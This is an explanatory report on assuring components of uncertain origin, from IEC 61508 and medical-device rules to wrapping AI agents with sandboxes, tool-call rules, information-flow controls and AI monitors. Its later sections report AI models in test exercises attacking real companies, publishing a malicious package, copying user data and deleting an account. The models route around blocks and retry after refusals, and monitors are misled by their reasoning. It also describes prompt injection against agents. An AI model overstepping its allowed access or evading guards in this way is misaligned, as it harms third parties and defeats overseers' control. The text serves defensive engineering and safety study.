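A guard is only one way to justify a component of uncertain origin. In 2001, the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published two studies it had commissioned from the consultancy Adelard. One summarises the evidence buyers are likely to have about an existing component, and the other explains how to use it in a safety argument under IEC 61508. Adelard's *Reports* notes that the studies express their authors' opinions, not necessarily HSE policy. HSE offered them as an illustration of a principled approach and invited comments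 before issuing its own guidance.

Bishop and colleagues advise integrators to consider the component's dangerous failures while they can still change the architecture. The possible defences include wrappers, physical separation, a second component from a different source, and external interlocks. The choice depends partly on cost, including the cost of keeping the evidence up to date while the system is in use. If adequate evidence would be too expensive, the integrator may do better without the component.

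DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts, combined several such defences. It displayed the user's inputs again so the user could notice if the interface had corrupted them. It also used interval arithmetic, which calculates a range that must contain the answer. If a calculation is numerically unstable, the range becomes very wide, so the user knows not to rely on the result. Neither check requires access to the compiler or Windows.

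Bishop and colleagues recommend an "evidence profile" for each component, covering its tests, analysis and field experience. The integrator also needs a way to report faults and a justified work-around for each fault. An organisation can reduce the risk further by standardising on a few components and trying new versions in less critical systems first. This also produces evidence for later, more demanding uses.

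### What "proven in use" requires

Manufacturers and users often want to argue that a product must be safe because it has worked for years. IEC 61508 allows a version of this argument, called *proven in use*, and the related standard for process plants, IEC 61511, has a similar route called *prior use*. IEC considers such experience sufficient on its own only in rare cases. For software that developers have not already verified to the required level, the 2000 edition sets out these criteria:

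- the specification has not changed;
- the software has run in different applications;
- it has at least a year of service history;
- it has enough operating time or demands for the required safety level;
- the experience relates to a known pattern of demands on the software's functions;
- it has had no safety-related failures.

The edition gives two examples of how much failure-free operation is enough. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails on fewer than one demand in 100 requires 300 demands without a failure. Showing with 99.9% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 100,000 requires 690,000 demands without a failure, which would take almost 19 years if 100 sites each called on the software once a day.

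For hardware and complete systems, IEC lists at least 100,000 operating hours across ten systems in different applications, which would take about 14 months if all ten ran continuously. Zero failures in that time would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three per 100,000 hours. The lowest safety level for continuously operating systems requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. This much field experience can therefore support a safety argument, but it does not statistically prove that a system meets even the lowest level.

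According to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, a proven-in-use claim also cannot replace the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of dangerous random hardware failures, or the requirements for what a system must do when it detects a fault. For instance, even if a sensor has a fine record, the designer must still decide what the plant should do when the sensor reports that it has failed.

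### Why years of operation often fail as evidence

*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a case that reviewers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered between 2008 and 2010. An American company and its partner wanted to use software in new reactors on the grounds that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting that claim. The number of years is not enough to decide, because it doesn't show what the software did in that time or who would have noticed a failure.

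A new system may make demands on a component that the old one never made. Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed faster. On its first flight in 1996, the higher speed produced a number too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the rocket was lost. Users who claim that a component is proven in use must therefore have evidence that its earlier application is "clearly comparable", in the words of the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023).

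Even in the same application, long operation tests only the functions that the system uses. IEC gives the example of a routine that detects hardware faults. If the hardware never fails, the routine never has a fault to detect, so years of operation don't show whether it works. The same applies to most guards. A boiler's pressure limiter, for example, may be in service for ten years without ever being needed.

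Users may not report a failure, either because they restart the device and forget about the problem or because they don't recognise it as a failure. If they report one failure in ten and the device fails 20 times, the chance that the manufacturer receives no reports is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At that reporting rate, the upper limit on the failure rate that can be inferred from an absence of reports is ten times higher than from an absence of failures. The 61508 Association therefore expects users to have a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

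Airlines have an advantage over most buyers of ordinary commercial software, few of whom have anything comparable to aviation's system for reporting and correcting faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a legal framework in which operators promptly report incidents and authorities can order corrections or ground a fleet. They also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

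A product may keep its name while its software changes many times. The 61508 Association asks for records of firmware revisions, and IEC asks for the exact version in each system. If a manufacturer has sold a sensor for 15 years but replaced its firmware last spring, the current firmware has less than a year of service, too little to meet even the simplest of IEC's criteria.

A component's good safety record may be due to the protection around it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reused software from earlier models that had hardware interlocks. Its manufacturer relied on software for much of the protection those interlocks had provided. Between 1985 and 1987, at least six patients received massive overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the earlier Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks had kept the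 fault from harming anyone or attracting much attention.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that their software will fail when they classify it by the harm it could do. They may, however, take account of protection outside the software. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B for less serious injury, and class A for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. Higher classes require more development work and documentation.

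If a software fault in a drug pump could cause a fatal overdose, the software belongs in class C. The manufacturer may be able to put the software in a lower class if a separate mechanical limiter keeps the flow too low for an overdose to cause serious injury. Since a 2015 amendment, such protection can also be an independent software system or a healthcare procedure. Protective software takes its class from the harm it is meant to prevent, so a program that replaced the mechanical limiter would be in class C.

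IEC 62304 also uses the abbreviation SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". Manufacturers must specify what they need such software to do and what hardware and other software it requires. If its failure could contribute to a hazard, they must at least evaluate the supplier's published list of known problems for the version they use. An integrator can do all of this without access to the source code. These steps leave undiscovered faults to testing and to protection elsewhere in the device.

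The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives external protection less credit when deciding how much documentation to request. Its 2023 guidance asks for more extensive documentation if a software failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer has to assess that risk before taking any protective measures into account, so a limiter can make the pump safe enough to sell without reducing the documentation needed for its software.

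The FDA's original 1999 guidance on off-the-shelf software also described a case in which a guard might not be enough. If the software remained a major concern after the manufacturer had reduced its hazards, the FDA expected evidence that the software's developer had used appropriate methods, for example from an audit. If an audit was impossible, the software might not be suitable for the device. British nuclear inspectors take a similar position when a buyer cannot obtain the source code for a highly critical smart device.

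### Where the rules agree and disagree

The rules for aircraft, railways and medical devices all base the rigor required of a guard on the severity of the hazard. If the component's failure could kill someone, developers have to build the guard as if its own failure could too. They also have to keep faults in the component from disabling the guard, and provide either a safe state or a backup that can carry on. None of these rules sets a minimum probability that the guard will catch a design fault. Developers have to show that they designed and verified the guard rigorously. This is easier to assess, but it doesn't give engineers a number to use in the p(1 − c) formula.

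The rules differ most on whether a guard reduces the work required on the component. DO-178C, ASTM's practice and IEC 62304 all let developers do less work on a well-guarded component. The FDA's documentation rules do not, and Britain's nuclear regulator expects evidence about a computer system even when it has a backup. Doing less work makes sense if the guard covers the hazard. The stricter approach protects against being wrong about that, which is why it appeals to a regulator that has to consider a large release of radioactive material.

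The standards also differ in how far they rely on people. The ASTM practice allows a pilot to serve as the recovery function, and IEC 62304 accepts healthcare procedures as protection. In its industrial standard, the IEC asks designers to restrict the need for human intervention to "an absolute minimum". A trained pilot with a hand near the controls is probably a better backup than a plant operator who has not had to intervene for three years, but even the pilot needs enough time to notice the problem and take over.

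Under these rules, each new version of a component weakens a proven-in-use claim, while run-time assurance is meant to remain valid as long as the guard's assumptions still hold. If a supplier often updates a component, the integrator therefore has to base most of the safety argument on the guard.

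## How do AI agents differ from the components wrappers were built for?

Engineers developed wrappers for components with narrow jobs, such as holding a boiler's pressure steady or setting a railway signal. The integrator cannot repair an AI agent either, but an agent is harder to guard because it accepts almost any text, works towards a goal, and changes whenever the vendor updates the model. In other respects, it is easier to guard than a boiler. Much of its work is digital, so a wrapper can record, delay or limit it, and engineers can run the same agent thousands of times in tests.

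### No complete list of hazards

In de C. Guerra and colleagues' version of the boiler experiment, the air-flow controller's wrapper needed only eight constraints. The team could write them because the traffic consisted of a few numbers with known ranges. An AI agent reads and writes text, and it often has a tool that runs any program it writes. With such a tool, the unrequired functionality, P − R, includes anything a program can do on the computer and network it runs on. No integrator can work out what would happen if each of those functions went wrong.

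The integrator can limit the kinds of damage an agent can do by granting it fewer tools. If an agent can only look up and cancel bookings, ordinary program code can enforce many of the rules. This doesn't work as well for an agent that writes software or administers servers, because it needs broad tools to be useful.

Some of an agent's inputs may also come from people who want it to misbehave. Unlike the wear and electrical noise that corrupt a boiler's sensor readings, these people can adapt when an engineer adds a check. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that new kinds of hostile input got past a commercial guard within three months of its release. A guard's coverage also depends on the mix of errors, which an attacker can choose. A guard with 91% coverage in ordinary use may catch only 10% of one rare type of error, and an attacker who discovers that type can send only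 that type.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Four incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show what can happen when a wrapper rests on a false assumption (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Each involved a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment connected them to the real internet.

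| Model | What led it away from the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that gave it internet access | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag, but found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Attacked the company; in one run, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
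| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information |

In one run, Mythos 5 usually described the systems it encountered as part of a simulation, despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic's researchers later showed each tool's output from that run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

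The researchers also restarted the model from points shortly before it committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the systems were real, it wrote more often that they might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. Only an explicit statement that a computer was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

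Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it also attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, though it acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

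The tests relied on the network being isolated. Anthropic normally leaves its product safeguards off in such exercises because they would flag too much of the intended work. The network was not isolated, so the outer barrier was missing and few others remained. The models had also been told that the network was isolated, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. This resembles a common-cause failure in which the shared fault is a false statement rather than a broken thermometer.

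A wrapper should therefore check its own assumptions while it runs. A short program inside the test network could try to contact a known outside address before the exercise and every minute during it, and stop the exercise if it got a reply. It would need no AI and no information about the model. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

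Some agents cannot be isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions. The wrapper for such an agent needs a list of systems the agent may contact and network rules that enforce that list. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions did not even specify which systems were in scope.

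### When an agent tries another route

An AI agent chooses its actions to achieve a result, so when a wrapper blocks one action, the agent can use that refusal to choose the next. A faulty boiler controller may repeat a bad command, but it doesn't look for another way to heat the water when a wrapper blocks the burner.

Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package after about 67 actions. PyPI, the public repository, required an email address to register, so the model tried one email provider after another. It also looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one. It published the package roughly 1,300 actions later. Many of the steps in between, such as opening an email account, are harmless in most settings. A guard that judges each action separately could approve them all without detecting that they lead to publication.

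Anthropic also calculated how a guard from its programming product would have responded to three of the incidents. This guard judges each proposed action and gives the agent a reason when it refuses one. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. These percentages don't measure how much damage the guard would have prevented, because many of the actions were harmless and one refusal at the right moment can prevent the damage. The agent's behavior after a refusal matters more. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was refused again. Anthropic expects that the guard would have stopped Mythos 5 in most cases, but did not test this enough to give a rate.

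Repeated attempts weaken a guard that looks strong on a single action. If the guard stops each attempt with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − cᵏ

If a wrapper blocks each dangerous attempt with probability c = 0.99, the chance that at least one gets through is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A fixed rule refuses the same action every time, so repeating it gains nothing, but an agent that learns from each refusal may succeed more often than these figures suggest. The wrapper can limit the risk by counting refusals and stopping the agent after the third, which keeps the chance that a dangerous action gets through to about 3%. Anthropic's guard asks the user what to do after three refusals in a row.

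An even better defence is to restrict the result instead of the routes to it. A spending limit at the bank, for example, works no matter how the agent requests a payment.

Agents also respond to information that a boiler controller could not interpret. When researchers reran Opus 4.7 from the point where it had found the real company, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero. In another experiment, the researchers gave the internal model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns every time they restarted it from the point where it discovered that its target was down.

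The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up on its own. The command for ending the task failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried seven more times before the session ended. A wrapper should therefore give an agent a working way to stop, much as a boiler's wrapper needs a working switch for the burner.

Instructions are still a poor substitute for a network block, which doesn't lose its effect as the agent keeps working. When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

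An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a guard. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews completed work, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. However, hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. The monitor caught the internal model's break-in only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

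Models also differ in how persistently they push against a boundary when run as agents. Anthropic simulated programming jobs that could not be completed without probing or breaking out of the permitted environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. The update helped in this case, but an integrator who had measured a guard's performance with the old model would have had to measure it again.

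### When the vendor changes the model

Making a component safer can make the monitor that guards it less effective. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrates this with a simulated self-driving car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used conventional software and its own laser sensor to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. The researchers saved five versions of the network at different stages of training and tested each on 2,400 trips with varying amounts of traffic, leaving the monitor unchanged.

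The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. Then they replayed the same trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash, to count how many of the network's crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
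|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the later network was safer on its own, but the car as a whole was less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the later network alone caused 26% fewer crashes, but the share that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, so the car crashed 18% more often. Engineers who assumed that the monitor's coverage had not changed would have underestimated the later car's average crash rate by 39%.

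Let p₁ and c₁ be the component's rate of dangerous errors and the guard's coverage before an update, and p₂ and c₂ the same quantities afterwards. The update makes the whole system safer only if

p₂(1 − c₂) < p₁(1 − c₁)

Coverage can fall without harm increasing. Suppose an agent makes 80 simple errors and 20 subtle ones a month, and the guard catches 95% of the simple errors and none of the subtle ones. Coverage is 76%, and 24 errors get through. If an update eliminates 70 of the simple errors, coverage falls to 32%, but the number of errors that get through also falls, to about 20 or 21. Harm increases only if the update also introduces errors that the guard misses. This must have happened in the simulation, since the number of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent went up.

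The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, and the experiment excluded accidents caused by unnecessary braking, so the monitor could only help. When both had the monitor, even the fifth network was safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. They conclude that engineers need to assess the component and the monitor together whenever the component changes.

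This seems to conflict with ASTM's practice for aircraft, which lets developers change a guarded component with little further approval work. The difference is whether the guard's coverage depends on the component. A payment limit stops every payment above £1,000, whichever model requests it, so updating the model does not affect the limit's coverage of that hazard. An update can change the coverage of a monitor that catches most dangerous behaviour, because that coverage depends on which errors the component makes. An integrator who expects frequent updates therefore has good reason to use fixed limits for the most serious hazards.

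One type of guard, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values as the model processes a request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes, depending on the method, became substantially worse at telling apart the two kinds of input they were trained to separate. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power, only 1% to 3% did. Probes can also be easy to repair. In a smaller set of tests, Duan restored every probe that needed it by realigning the new model's internal values with the old ones.

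In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would take a service with 1,000 harmless requests a day from about ten false alarms to about 150. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. In the comparisons where the researchers tried it, resetting the threshold with stored harmless requests brought the average false-alarm rate close to its target.

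An integrator who uses a closed model cannot install such a probe. Duan points out that text-only guards are easier to move between models. But the monitor in the driving simulation also worked entirely from outside, and it still lost coverage.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of new ones. It measures the change between versions t and t + 1 as

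D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g(x) is the system's decision about request x, such as to answer, refuse or ask a person. If 30 of 1,000 decisions differ, D is 3%, and someone can inspect those 30. The measure cannot show whether a change is good or bad. It also misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because the decision to answer stays the same.

### What digital actions make easier

Agents often leave more time to intervene than machines do. A guard in a car may have less than two seconds to prevent a collision. The runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish the package. A person who checked the work hourly would probably have had several chances to stop it. A wrapper can also create time by holding an email or a payment until someone approves it.

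Simple limits on time and computing power work regardless of an agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 was preparing a second malicious package when its session timed out, and the early version of Opus 4.6 stopped when it used up its computing allowance. Both limits took effect too late to prevent harm, but tighter ones would have ended the runs sooner.

Complete records let people investigate errors long afterwards. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. But logs alone don't stop errors, and Anthropic didn't discover the Opus 4.6 incident of January 2026 until August.

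Digital actions are not always reversible either. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the harm could have been worse. The owner of a deleted account may be able to restore it from a backup, but nobody can make personal data private again once an intruder has copied it. A wrapper should therefore delay disclosures and publications more readily than changes to a backed-up file.

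Engineers can also test an agent on a scale that is impossible with a reactor. If each run lasts 20 hours and 1,000 copies run at once, the 46,000 failure-free runs that support a failure probability of one in 10,000 take about 38 days. Engineers can also restart an agent just before a mistake, change one detail and see what the agent does, as Anthropic did, but they can't do this with a real reactor.

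These tests are informative only if the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. Unlike a pressure valve, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct this time. The simulation software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic warns that models may also behave better when they recognise a test. More runs would make these percentages more precise, but would not show how often the models would cause harm if they believed the situation was real.

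## How well do today's wrappers for AI agents work?

Integrators can choose among wrappers for AI agents that range from operating-system limits that engineers can verify by conventional methods to a person clicking "approve". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example useful for comparing them. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The agent reads the emails and then proposes a tool call, made up of a tool's name, such as "send email", and its arguments, here an address and a text.

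The call may have the wrong address or include something confidential. The agent may also be following a stranger's instructions in one of the emails as if the user had written them, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. A wrapper has to decide whether to allow the call, and each kind of wrapper has different information available.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses that the integrator has allowed. The operating system enforces the limits. If the integrator has not allowed the mail server's address, the agent can still propose an email, but the connection to the server fails. The sandbox needs no AI and no information about the agent's reasoning, so it can be an assured guard.

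The assurance covers only the rule that the sandbox enforces. Once an agent that has to send email is given access to the mail server, the sandbox passes every email, whoever the recipient is. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends adding checks on individual tool calls. An integrator can also get the configuration wrong, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys some more specialised wrappers. One intercepts requests from an agent's web browser, and another confines the separate programs that provide the agent's tools. Because these wrappers act where a program accesses the network or the computer's files, they can catch actions that a check on the agent's proposed calls would miss. They work only if every route to the protected resource passes through them.

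The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous actions its sandbox stops or how much work it prevents.

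A programming language can enforce finer limits. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its programs in a language where opening a file requires a token granting permission to use a particular folder. A program that tries to name a file without such a token fails the language's checks and never runs. The agent cannot widen a token, but it can narrow one to a subfolder and pass it to a second agent, which a sandbox with a fixed list of folders doesn't allow. The drawback is that the agent has to do all its work in this language.

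### Rules that check each tool call

A permission system checks the call itself. For the email, a rule might allow "send email" only if the address is the manager's. A short program can make this check regardless of why the agent chose the address.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, pauses the transfer and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action instead, or have a language model re-examine the plan.

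They tested the rules on an agent that controls a household robot, using ten categories of hazardous instructions, such as those that would break something. The robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without rules and none in any category with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took one to three milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

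Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Still, some of the rules should work outside the test. One rule, which prevented 96 hazards, allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. Because it listed permitted objects rather than forbidden ones, it would also protect an object nobody thought of, such as a camera.

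Results for a programming agent were more mixed. Given risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the other 89 were harmless because the agent had not included the flaw that the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the programs outside the two categories where this happened. On inspection, the researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless too.

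Writing rules takes work, so the researchers also had a language model write them from a tenth of the test cases and tested them on the rest. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot's hazards. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering houseplants. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. In a driving simulation, the model's rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, while human-written rules prevented all eight.

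Whether such a rule is an assured guard depends on what it checks. A rule that compares an amount with a £1,000 limit qualifies. A rule about laptops works only if the robot recognises a laptop, and a rule that uses a language model to check the agent's decision makes the guard itself depend on AI.

A fixed rule also has to suit the task. An agent that summarises emails today may book a flight tomorrow, and nobody wants to write new rules for every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Conventional software then controls the revisions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The system applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

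A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. An automated solver, a program that settles such logical questions, makes the comparison. If the model proposes to allow more, somebody has to approve the change.

In the email example, the first policy might allow the agent to look up the manager's address and read the emails. Allowing it to send email to that address expands the policy and needs approval. If a planted instruction then causes the model to propose a second recipient, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Calls that match no rule fail by default.

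Shi and colleagues measured how often planted instructions succeeded in two fixed test sets, using an older model, GPT-4o.

| Test set | Successful without the wrapper | Successful with it | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | 94% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, every policy expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures in ASB happened because the model had allowed a tool that looked closely related to the task. When a person reviewed the policies in AgentDojo, no planted instruction succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates there were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

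Engineers can assure the solver and the program that checks each call, but they cannot assure the policy that these enforce if a language model wrote it. They can, however, verify that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that rules written by people are also error-prone, and that checking tool calls does not prevent harmful text in the agent's replies.

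Many programming agents have a cruder version of these rules, which compares the text of a command with a list of patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* criticises this approach because an agent can write the same command in many ways, and the comparison checks only its wording. Users think in terms of files ("it may change anything in this folder"), but the agent asks them to approve long lines of code.

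### Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

A permission rule checks a tool call but not where its contents came from. As Ray's paired tool calls showed, a call caused by a planted instruction can be identical to one the user wanted. To tell them apart, a wrapper has to track which data influenced the agent's decision.

One way is to divide the work between two language models, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but cannot call any tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design, extends this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. In the email example, the plan would be to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. A stranger's instruction might spoil the summary, but it could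 not add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that this works even if nobody can inspect the model, because the protection is in the software around it.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft combine the separation with labels in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data carries one label for how secret it is and another for how trustworthy its source is. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the stricter labels. If the agent reads an email from outside the company, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and a policy can then forbid it to email external addresses.

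This would soon leave the agent unable to act, so FIDES can store the text of an email in a variable that the planning model uses without reading the text. The planning model can then have "the summary in variable x" sent to the manager and remain trusted. If it needs information from the text, a quarantined model supplies it in a restricted format, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for planted instructions.

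With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. With the policies turned off, its extra components lowered the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Any design of this kind still has difficulty with some tasks that require the agent to act on instructions in the data, such as completing today's entries in a user's to-do list.

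Newer models have made the standard test less informative. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, four models from 2026 resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo even without data rules. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case by making the part of the agent that reads untrusted data obey every planted instruction. The table shows the results for 735 runs per model.

| Model | Planted instructions resisted without data rules | Resisted with data rules | Tasks completed without data rules | Tasks completed with data rules |
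|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 100% | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84% | 100% | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 100% | 494 | 294 |

The rules stopped everything, even though the component that read the data had failed completely. They also prevented between 33% and 44% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. In a comparison without forced failures, the newer system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. The researchers suggest letting calls that satisfy the rules go ahead and having a person review the others.

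Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to wrap, because they normally look at the screen before every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches in AgentDojo. The wrapped agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

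False information on the screen can still make such an agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. Foerster and colleagues explain that a data policy does not solve this because a click at a certain point on the screen might log in or delete a file, whereas "send email" has a clear meaning that a rule can refer to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together, with the same limit. Untrusted data cannot add actions to the joint plan, but it can determine which of the planned actions the agents take.

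Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost work. *APPA* (2026) opens untrusted data in a separate, confined branch, so that the agent's main work stays trusted. It completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. For attacks like those in the test, the success rate is therefore below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that systems of this type often relax their own guarantee to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine exactly where they do so.

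The software that tracks the labels is conventional, and researchers have proved important properties of some versions, so it can serve as an assured guard against strangers who try to steer the agent. It does not protect against the agent's own mistakes. If the user has two managers and the agent picks the wrong one, the email still goes out because all the data involved is trusted.

### AI models as guards

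A language model can judge things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a user who wrote "clean up my old branches" meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a guard called auto mode that uses a language model in this way. Anthropic also applied such a guard to its cybersecurity incidents after the fact.

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project and take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without further checks. A language model checks everything else in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision. For the email, the guard would compare the address and text with what the user had asked for.

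The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the guard into a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

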